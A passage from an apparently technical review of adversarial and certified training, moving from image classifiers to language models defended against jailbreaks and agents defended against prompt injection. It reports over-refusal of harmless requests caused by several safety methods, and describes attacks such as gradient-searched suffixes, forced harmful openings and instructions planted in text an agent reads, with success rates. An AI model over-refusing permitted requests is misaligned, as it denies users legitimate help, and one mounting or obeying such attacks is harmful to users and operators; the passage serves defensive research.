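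### A penalty on the gradient

Unlike one-step training, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty never runs an attack. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with the loss

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

Here L is the loss on the clean image, ε = 4/255 is the attack size, and σ = 0.225 converts ε into the network's rescaled pixel units. Relative to the classification loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as in the first-order formula from the previous section.

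| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Share of the robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% | |
| Attack of 1/255 | 0% | 72.04% | 72.46% | 99% |
| Attack of 2/255 | 0% | 66.20% | 67.38% | 98% |
| Attack of 4/255 | 0% | 51.58% | 56.12% | 92% |

Training with the penalty takes 63% as long per batch as adversarial training with a three-step attack. The gap in robust accuracy between the two methods grows from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, though the adversarially trained model was trained only against attacks at 4/255. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, with a matching cut in the classification weight, raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points.

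Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the same network with one-step attacks and random starts. At epoch 43, just before it collapsed, this one-step model was 0.8 points less robust than the penalty model, which never collapsed. By epoch 57, the one-step model scored 52% under the one-step attack but 9.78% under a 100-step attack.

They ran several checks for masking:

| Check | What masking could produce | Result for the penalty model |
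|---|---|---|
| Make the attack much larger | Accuracy stays above zero | Accuracy falls smoothly toward zero |
| Copy attacks from the adversarially trained model | Copied attacks beat direct ones | 63.59% accuracy under copied attacks, 54% under direct ones |
| Double AutoAttack's gradient steps | Many more attacks succeed | 0.02 points more succeed |
| Add attacks with other losses | Many more attacks succeed | 0.08 points more succeed |

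This, together with AutoAttack's gradient-free search, makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation. An attack designed to break this particular penalty would be a stronger test. No independent team appears to have repeated the ImageNet comparison.

### Why the penalty failed with ReLU units

Gradient penalties were an old idea and had a poor record. But Finlay and Oberman had trained ImageNet models with one in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and called the method competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues dispute that any earlier penalty was competitive on ImageNet, and attribute the difference largely to the network's activation function.

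A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Reducing a gradient penalty requires computing how the network's slope changes when the weights change. For a single unit, ReLU(wx + b), the slope with respect to x is w when wx + b is positive, and a small change in b doesn't affect it. A larger change in b could switch the unit off and bring the slope to zero, but the derivative doesn't capture this. Smooth units such as GeLU and SiLU bend gradually, so a small change in b does change the slope, and training can use that information.

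To test this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean images | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% | 22% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% | 92% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% | 92% |

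Replacing ReLU with smooth units raised robust accuracy by at most 1.8 points with adversarial training, but by more than 23 points with the penalty. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also did badly on clean images, so the penalty had disrupted training as a whole. Even smooth networks crashed during training if the learning rate started too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes.

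### What the penalty leaves out

The remaining gap is consistent with the curvature problem from the previous section. At clean images, the penalized and adversarially trained transformers have gradients of the same average length, 0.31, and similar curvature. Both quantities grow faster in the penalized model as the input moves toward an attack. Near each image, the penalized model's loss departs from a straight line by about 2.3 times as much, on average, as the adversarially trained model's.

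Searching for bad inputs still helps. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave the adversarially trained model one more epoch of training with the penalty applied to attacked images, its robust accuracy rose slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%.

Results are weaker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalty scored 39.60%, which is 94% of adversarial training's 42.05%. But Pan's benchmark lists 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights on a similar network, and the penalty's score would be about 78% of that. This comparison is rough because the training setups differ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' baseline may also have been weak, since its label indicates that it was trained on attacks of 4/255, half the size used in the test.

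Experiments showed that the direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. A different penalty encouraged the gradient to line up with the edges in each image, without limiting the gradient's size or using attacks. It reached 35.02% on ImageNet, or 62% of the adversarial gain.

### Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far have been tested only against known attacks. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

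The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Training usually just adds the same kind of noise to the training images, with no inner loop. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label appears with probability at least p > ½, then no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the answer, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

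Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof finds the most fragile classifier among all those that give the winning label with probability p. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack. A shift of length r lowers its probability of giving that label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and every other classifier with the same p keeps at least that probability under the same shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the worst-case probability from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

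Smoothing shifts computation from training to use. A developer can't know the exact probability p that a noisy copy of an image gets the most common label, so they have to estimate a lower bound from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius R to about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

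### The dimension limit

A Euclidean radius is poorly suited to an attacker who can change every pixel. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d, or about 388ε. The radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of only 0.0017 (0.42/255) per value, about a tenth of the 4/255 in the ImageNet tests above. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the same radius covers about 2.9/255 per value.

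Three papers from 2020 proved that choosing a different kind of noise does not remove the problem:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√d.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that noise strong enough to protect every possible classifier must have a standard deviation of order ε√d at almost every pixel. For ImageNet at 4/255 that is about 6, ignoring constant factors, or six times the distance from black to white.
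- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, reached a similar 1/√d limit for any certificate that uses only how often each label appears under noise.

These limits apply to what smoothing can prove, so a smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate shows. A method that used more information about the network could also avoid these limits. High resolution is slightly less of a problem than the formulas suggest, because a larger copy of the same picture stays recognizable under stronger noise. If σ can double when the width and height double, the certified change per pixel stays the same. But once the noise hides the picture, increasing σ further only lowers p.

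### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation deals with changes to every pixel directly. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out a range for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and can vary by r on either side, then a linear layer with weights W and offsets b gives

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a single layer this is the exact worst-case formula for a linear classifier. An activation such as ReLU is applied to both ends of each range. At the last layer, if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted attack can succeed.

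Training on these ranges minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while training on attacks minimizes a lower bound. Training on the ranges also requires no search and takes roughly two forward passes instead of one.

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore how the values of different units depend on each other. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and the network's margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The two ReLU terms are never both positive, so the true margin is at least 0.5. Interval bounds let both terms equal 1 at once, which gives a lowest margin of −0.5, so the proof fails.

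Networks trained on bounds tighter than interval bounds have often ended up with worse certified accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. Some tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly, or depend on the weights in such a complicated way that gradient descent makes poor progress. Interval bounds change continuously and are comparatively simple to optimize. Training can also tighten interval bounds by steering the network away from features that cancel each other, though this usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

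Some of the looseness in interval bounds is unavoidable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying three points, interval bounds fail to prove some true statement about its robustness. They also constructed sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness. But Baader, Mirman and Vechev had shown in 2019 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds, though training may not find such a network.

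### Combining attacks with bounds

The most successful certified training for standard ReLU networks again uses attacks during training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need*, search for a damaging input and then compute interval bounds for a small region around it. The smaller region gives tighter bounds but leaves out part of the uncertainty set during training. De Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, blend the loss from an attack with the loss from interval bounds. In both cases a slower, more exact verifier checks the finished network, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the approximations used in training.

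Hybrids help more against small attacks than large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they raised certified accuracy from about 53% with interval training alone to about 63%. At 8/255, the static interval bound alone does about as well as the hybrids, and both reach about 35%. Networks designed so that their outputs cannot change faster than their inputs reached about 40% at 8/255 in work by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), and they need no inner loop.

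Provable robustness still comes with lower accuracy. Networks with the best certified results at 8/255 classify only a little over half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, far fewer than adversarially trained networks do.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluated models, ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of defense that only obstruct gradients, and accepts results from stronger adaptive attacks when AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness.

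Adversarial training has produced the leading results. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a very large network and many synthetic training images. On ImageNet at 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, eight points above the result for their penalty. Part of that difference comes from size, because Swin-L is a larger version of the network they trained with the penalty.

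Extra data and larger networks have raised scores more than using several attack steps instead of one. Some of the gain from extra data may be an artifact, because synthetic images can closely resemble the test set. Pan warns that benchmarks can favor certain methods when information about the test images leaks into training choices.

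## Training language models on fixed attacks and internal perturbations

PGD made adversarial training computationally practical for image classifiers. Searching for attacks in text takes more compute, so developers of language models have relied more on fixed data or have searched for perturbations inside the network instead.

### Why the search is harder for text

PGD changes pixel values slightly, and the result is still a valid image. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly and get another valid token. The gradient can suggest which replacements may raise the loss, but the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to find out. There are far too many candidates to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of only 20 tokens.

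In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation R2D2 requires. This earlier method trains a chatbot against GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to append to a request. Each attack takes five steps, and each step runs the model forward 513 times and backward once, for a total of 2,570 passes. Training on one batch took 1,568 seconds on a high-end chip. GCG also searches only over appended text, whereas a real user can rephrase the whole request, invent a pretext or switch languages.

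Success is harder to measure too. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the wrong label, but deciding whether a reply is harmful requires a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Xhonneux and colleagues found unsafe replies that their judge had marked as safe. To avoid calling a judge at every step, attackers often maximize the probability of one chosen harmful reply. This probability is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for the other harmful replies the model might give.

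### Refusal examples

The simplest static method pairs harmful requests x with refusals r and makes the refusals more likely:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The sum gives every token of the refusal equal weight, yet training mostly changes the first few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but this rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

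*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the gradient. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss pushes that token's score up with strength 1 − p. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, and a later one has 0.95 because the words after "I cannot" are easy to predict. The loss then pushes the first token's score up with strength 0.98 and the later one's with strength 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that training barely changes predictions of late tokens if the model is nearly certain of them from the start. In their measurements, late tokens had probabilities closer to 0.5, so the real effect is probably milder than the theorem suggests.

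Refusal examples can also make a model too cautious about harmless requests that resemble attacks, as Wen and colleagues' comparison showed.

### Recovery from a harmful opening

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. If a model starts one 0.1% of the time and then continues 95% of the time, ordinary testing would produce a harmful reply about once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who can force the opening would get one 95% of the time.

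Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second probability. Their data consisted of 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful reply h and a refusal r. During training, the model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful reply, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time k is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss is

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

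The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′, so that it keeps giving them. Llama-2-7B-Chat became much harder to attack:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
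| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, third set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training data imitated forced openings, and after training this attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, while GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. For example, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, went from 46.3% to 46.6%. But such benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they are a poor check for over-refusal.

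Lyu and colleagues tested what fixed recovery examples leave out. They used attacks that act only on the start of a reply and attacks that can act anywhere in it, and compared the fixed examples with a small search. For each training example, the search scores 32 positions in the refusal and picks the one from which the current model is most inclined to turn harmful. The model then learns to recover from there. With 50 tokens of harmful text, attack success was as follows:

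| Training | Attack at the start | Attack anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Fixed recovery examples | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 11.0% | 3.4% |

The fixed examples produced as large a gain over the refusals-only model as the search did at the start of a reply, but only 75% as large a gain elsewhere. With 100 tokens of harmful text, that 75% fell to 64%. The comparison favors the search somewhat, because it trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. The fixed examples also all had 50-token openings, while Qi and colleagues used a wider range. A fixed dataset with more varied positions might close much of the gap.

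### Circuit breakers and consistency training

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of teaching it a particular refusal. The data are harmful exchanges in which the model complies, along with ordinary conversations. If z₀ stands for the original model's activations and z_θ for those of the model in training, the loss is roughly

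$$a\,\max\big(0,\cos(z_\theta(\text{harmful}), z_0(\text{harmful}))\big) + b\,\lVert z_\theta(\text{ordinary}) - z_0(\text{ordinary})\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training pushes it toward 0 on harmful text, which should prevent the model from continuing that text coherently. The other term limits changes to the activations on ordinary text. Neither term uses an attacker, so the loss is a static proxy.

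Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, attacked a published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 59 requests against the original model and on none against the circuit-breaker version. But at least one of five attack methods succeeded against the circuit-breaker version on 98 requests. The circuit-breaker version stayed helpful, answering 79.2% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 80.0% for the original.

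Consistency training pairs a plain request x with a disguised version x̃, such as the same request inside a role-play. The original model answers x, and training makes that answer y₀ more likely in response to x̃ by minimizing the loss −log π_θ(y₀ | x̃). Some versions match activations instead of words. The pairs can include harmless requests, so the model can learn to ignore the disguise instead of refusing whenever it sees one. But training on a fixed set of disguises doesn't test whether the model also ignores new ones. The method also copies any mistake in the original answer, including compliance with a harmful request that had no disguise.

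### Searching among embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings can shift by small amounts even though tokens cannot, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a vector δᵢ of limited length to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. It takes ten gradient steps toward a chosen harmful reply ŷ, and the model then trains on the result:

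$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) + \log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) - \log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes a refusal y more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third preserves ordinary answers y_u. Each term has its own weight, and cutoffs keep the first two from dominating. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT.

A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful reply with the original model's log-odds on the unattacked request, and penalizes the squared distance between the increase and a target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the target is 2, which means odds about 7.4 times higher. The penalty is the same for overshooting the target as for falling short by the same amount, which reduces the pressure to refuse everything.

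These methods search for attacks against the current model throughout training, so they are adversaries that need less compute rather than static proxies. Each attack takes 20 passes, compared with R2D2's 2,570, and a batch takes 3.2 seconds. The table below reports each model's results on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

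| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

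The harmless requests were commands such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful ones in the training data. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. Its training had taught it to refuse requests based on their phrasing, so it refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?"

Without its perturbations, CAPO is a static method with the same data and loss. This version lowered GCG success by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a difference of one request in each case. With the perturbations, GCG success fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-mini, so nearly all the protection came from the search for perturbations. A single gradient step seemed to be enough for that search, lowering GCG success on Gemma by 62.5 points. The test did not show the sudden collapse seen in image classifiers, but it was preliminary and covered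 only one model and one attack.

The weakness of the approach is its uncertainty set. Most shifted embeddings correspond to no real text, and a complete rewording usually lies far outside the permitted distance. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee protection against real prompts, so this protection has to be tested. It can fail, as PAIR's 77.5% success rate against the CAT version of Mistral shows. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the distance limit, embedding attacks broke all their models, which suggests that gradient masking did not cause the good results.

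### Searching deeper in the network

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to activations in later layers. If f turns a prompt into activations and g turns activations into a reply, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Researchers hope that later layers represent ideas more than wording, so that one perturbation stands for many different prompts. They usually use the method to make models resist jailbreaks, training them on thousands of harmful requests, but have also used it against hidden triggers.

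*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) replaces those requests with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions jailbreaks or dangerous requests. By default, training uses only statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", and the correct reply is "I do not agree with this statement". The attacker takes 16 gradient steps, perturbing the embeddings and four later layers together to push the model toward agreeing, and then the model gets four updates. Training takes minutes on one chip.

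After training, harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never succeeded on Qwen3-8B. The model refused 66% of a difficult set of harmless prompts that sound toxic, up from 53% before training. A version trained with standard latent adversarial training was similarly robust but refused 99% of those prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the standard method made the model slightly more robust to some attacks.

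It is unclear why this works. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that the network represents good character and the avoidance of harm in related ways. Training a model only to disagree might instead make it somewhat more reluctant in general, which would fit the rise from 53% to 66%. But reluctance alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in jailbreaks, since the model still answered a third of the prompts in a set chosen to provoke refusals.

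### Wider attacks and better targets

Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) broadens these searches. It samples many different harmful prompts from a diffusion language model, then searches for a damaging perturbation of each. The loss still raises the probability of a fixed refusal and lowers that of a fixed harmful reply.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B had learned to produce a specific refusal sentence more than it had learned to refuse in general. All 112 of its flat refusals of safe prompts were "Sorry, I can't do that." Training had made that sentence more likely and other refusals far less likely. When the testers forced the model's reply to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it stopped refusing directly and usually produced broken text, though it occasionally complied.

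Their own method, adversarial self-distillation, adds a live attacker to the idea behind consistency training. A student model replies to an attacked prompt x̃. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request x and gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's reply. For replies that a judge rates harmful, training reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

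averaged over the tokens. Suppose the student is partway into a harmful reply and gives continuing a 90% chance and turning back 10%, while the teacher's probabilities are the reverse. The divergence there is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. The student thus gets corrections at the points its own replies reach, whereas Qi and colleagues' examples correct it only along replies written in advance.

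If K is the total divergence over the rest of a reply, the student's chance of eventually refusing is within √(K/2) of the teacher's. With K = 0.02 and a teacher that recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. With K = 2, the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The bound is also useless if the teacher doesn't recover. In practice, the training loss only approximates K.

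This method takes a lot of compute because it rebuilds its collection of attacks against the latest model in every round, with about 228,000 attempts per round in the Llama experiment. The table gives the results on Llama-3-8B, with attack success measured on 100 harmful requests that were not in the self-distillation training set.

| Test | Undefended | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DAT | Self-distillation |
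|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 59% | 0% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 70% | 48% | 56% | 38% | 0% |
| Many random variants of the request | 100% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Plain request, sampled repeatedly | 37% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Prompts from a diffusion model | 99% | 92% | 92% | 15% | 0% |
| At least one of these | 100% | 98% | 96% | 47% | 8% |
| Safe lookalike prompts answered | 80.0% | 79.2% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 44.0% |

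Circuit breakers achieved 104% of DAT's robustness gain under GCG but 8% under prompts from a diffusion model. The share was 4% when a request counted as broken if any attack succeeded. A developer who tested only with GCG would have concluded that the static method was as robust as DAT and much more helpful.

The methods in the last two columns have an advantage because self-distillation trained on the same kinds of attack used in the test, and DAT trained on prompts like those in the fifth row. Their lead could be smaller on new kinds of attack. Both methods also made the model refuse about half of the safe prompts it had previously answered. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation reduced the share of safe prompts answered from 84.0% to 31.2%, and raised the refusal rate on safe questions built around words with two meanings from 8% to 68%.

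Training on ordinary conversations helps models keep answering safe prompts. After one round on Llama, the self-distilled model answered 75.6% of the safe prompts when training included these conversations and none when it didn't. A model trained on fixed refusals answered 40.4% with them and 1.2% without.

### When more attacks teach less

Developers can also run a search that takes a lot of compute once and keep what it finds. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIPETTE* on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The danger is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions from an attacker. Refusing isn't a good defense, because the user's task is legitimate and the agent has to finish it.

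Two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, trained attackers against a frozen agent, and He and colleagues saved every successful attack. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 training tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then trained agents on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised examples of correct behavior, and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which kept searching for ways to break the trained agent. The table gives the highest of the three success rates, with the size of each collection in brackets.

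| Collection | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | Qwen3-4B, supervised | Llama-8B, reinforcement | Llama-8B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer (4,282; 1,671) | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith (7,132; 1,783) | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE (8,299; 2,112) | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is striking, but it is a difference between 11 and 19 hijackings in only 40 test cases. If the two sets of outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. In the other three columns, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by one or two cases, and in one of them PISmith does better. The results are decent evidence that a larger collection need not help, but weak evidence that it does harm. The rates do not estimate everyday risk, because He and colleagues chose cases in which simpler attacks had already hijacked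 an undefended agent.

Their explanation is that the attackers found a few tricks and reused them. An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to look for a second trick once the first one works. Rewards for varied wording don't solve this, because it can rephrase the same trick indefinitely. PIPETTE's attacker instead gets a bonus for each successful attack of

$$1 - \text{ES}$$

where ES, a score from 0 to 1, is how fully the strategies already found explain the new attack. A reworded old trick scores near 1 and earns almost nothing. The list of strategies grows during training, so a new trick soon stops paying as well.

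The same score can measure what a collection covers. The strategies in RL-Hammer's Qwen collection scored about 0.20 on a set of unfamiliar attacks, while those in PIPETTE's scored about 0.60. PIPETTE's collection also gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four columns. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, the tools sampled attacks differently, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgment.

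Supervised training gave lower hijacking rates than reinforcement learning on every collection, but partly because it made the agents less able to complete any task, including the attacker's. On Llama-8B, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 40.2% to about 16% with the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections.

The complete PIPETTE method avoids most of this loss. Before each action, the agent checks whether the text it just read contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's goal. Training also rewards individual tokens that are more likely when the model has been told to ignore the injected text than when it has been told to obey it. With up to about 250 attempts per case, the stronger of the two searching attacks hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of the 40 cases before training and 10.0% after. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0%. Both models completed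 about as many ordinary tasks as before.

### Fixed data against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve published defenses, including some trained on fixed attacks and one trained with a min-max objective. *AutoPI* (2026) puts the attack success rate against most of the twelve above 90%. The original papers for most of these defenses reported rates near zero, so a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

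A min-max objective protects only against attacks that its simulated attacker can find during training, and a determined attacker can search longer afterward. Adding an inner loop therefore might not have prevented the defenses from failing, and their failure doesn't show that fixed data are useless.

A broken defense may still have increased the number of attempts an attack takes. Suppose each attempt against an undefended model succeeds 1% of the time, and training on old attacks lowers that to 0.1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success against the first model and a 10% chance against the second. With 5,000 attempts, both chances exceed 99%. The defense is therefore useful if the developer can limit or detect attempts, but adds little if an attacker can experiment in private on a copy of the model. Real attackers also learn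 from their failures, so the advantage would shrink faster than this calculation suggests.

PIPETTE's low hijacking rates are consistent with this. Its training attacks came from a single search against the original agent, yet they gave substantial protection against attackers that searched against the trained one. Those attackers had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions written specifically for PIPETTE. He et al. acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often, and that one round of searching cannot reveal weaknesses that training creates. Finding those weaknesses requires attacking the model again after training.

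## Training language models against a live attacker

A live attacker probes the model throughout training and learns from each attempt, so it can in principle find weaknesses that training creates.

The first trained attackers learned against a fixed target. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Perez and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, using reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that later automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. A fixed target encourages this repetition. Liu and colleagues found that 86.3% of an attacker's attacks used the same tactic when it trained against a fixed defender, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the defender learned too.

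### One round of self-play

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model for both roles, with different instructions for each. A round has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed request and rewrites it, keeping its aim. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The rest are harmless, such as a request for one that reads public files.
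2. The defender replies to the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed.
3. A judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Fixed rules turn those three labels into a reward for each role.
5. Reinforcement learning makes each role's output more likely if it earned more than that role's average, and less likely if it earned less.

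The attacker and defender both reason privately before they write. With this step, a Llama-3.1-8B defender answered 93.6% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with only 52.8% without it.

The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
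| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping the seed's intent. Without this bonus, the attacker could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender could safely refuse everything.

### What the safety theorem assumes

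Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at Nash equilibrium is safe against every prompt, but their theorem concerns a simpler game. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) spells out that game's reward: the defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 or more for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal, whatever the prompt.

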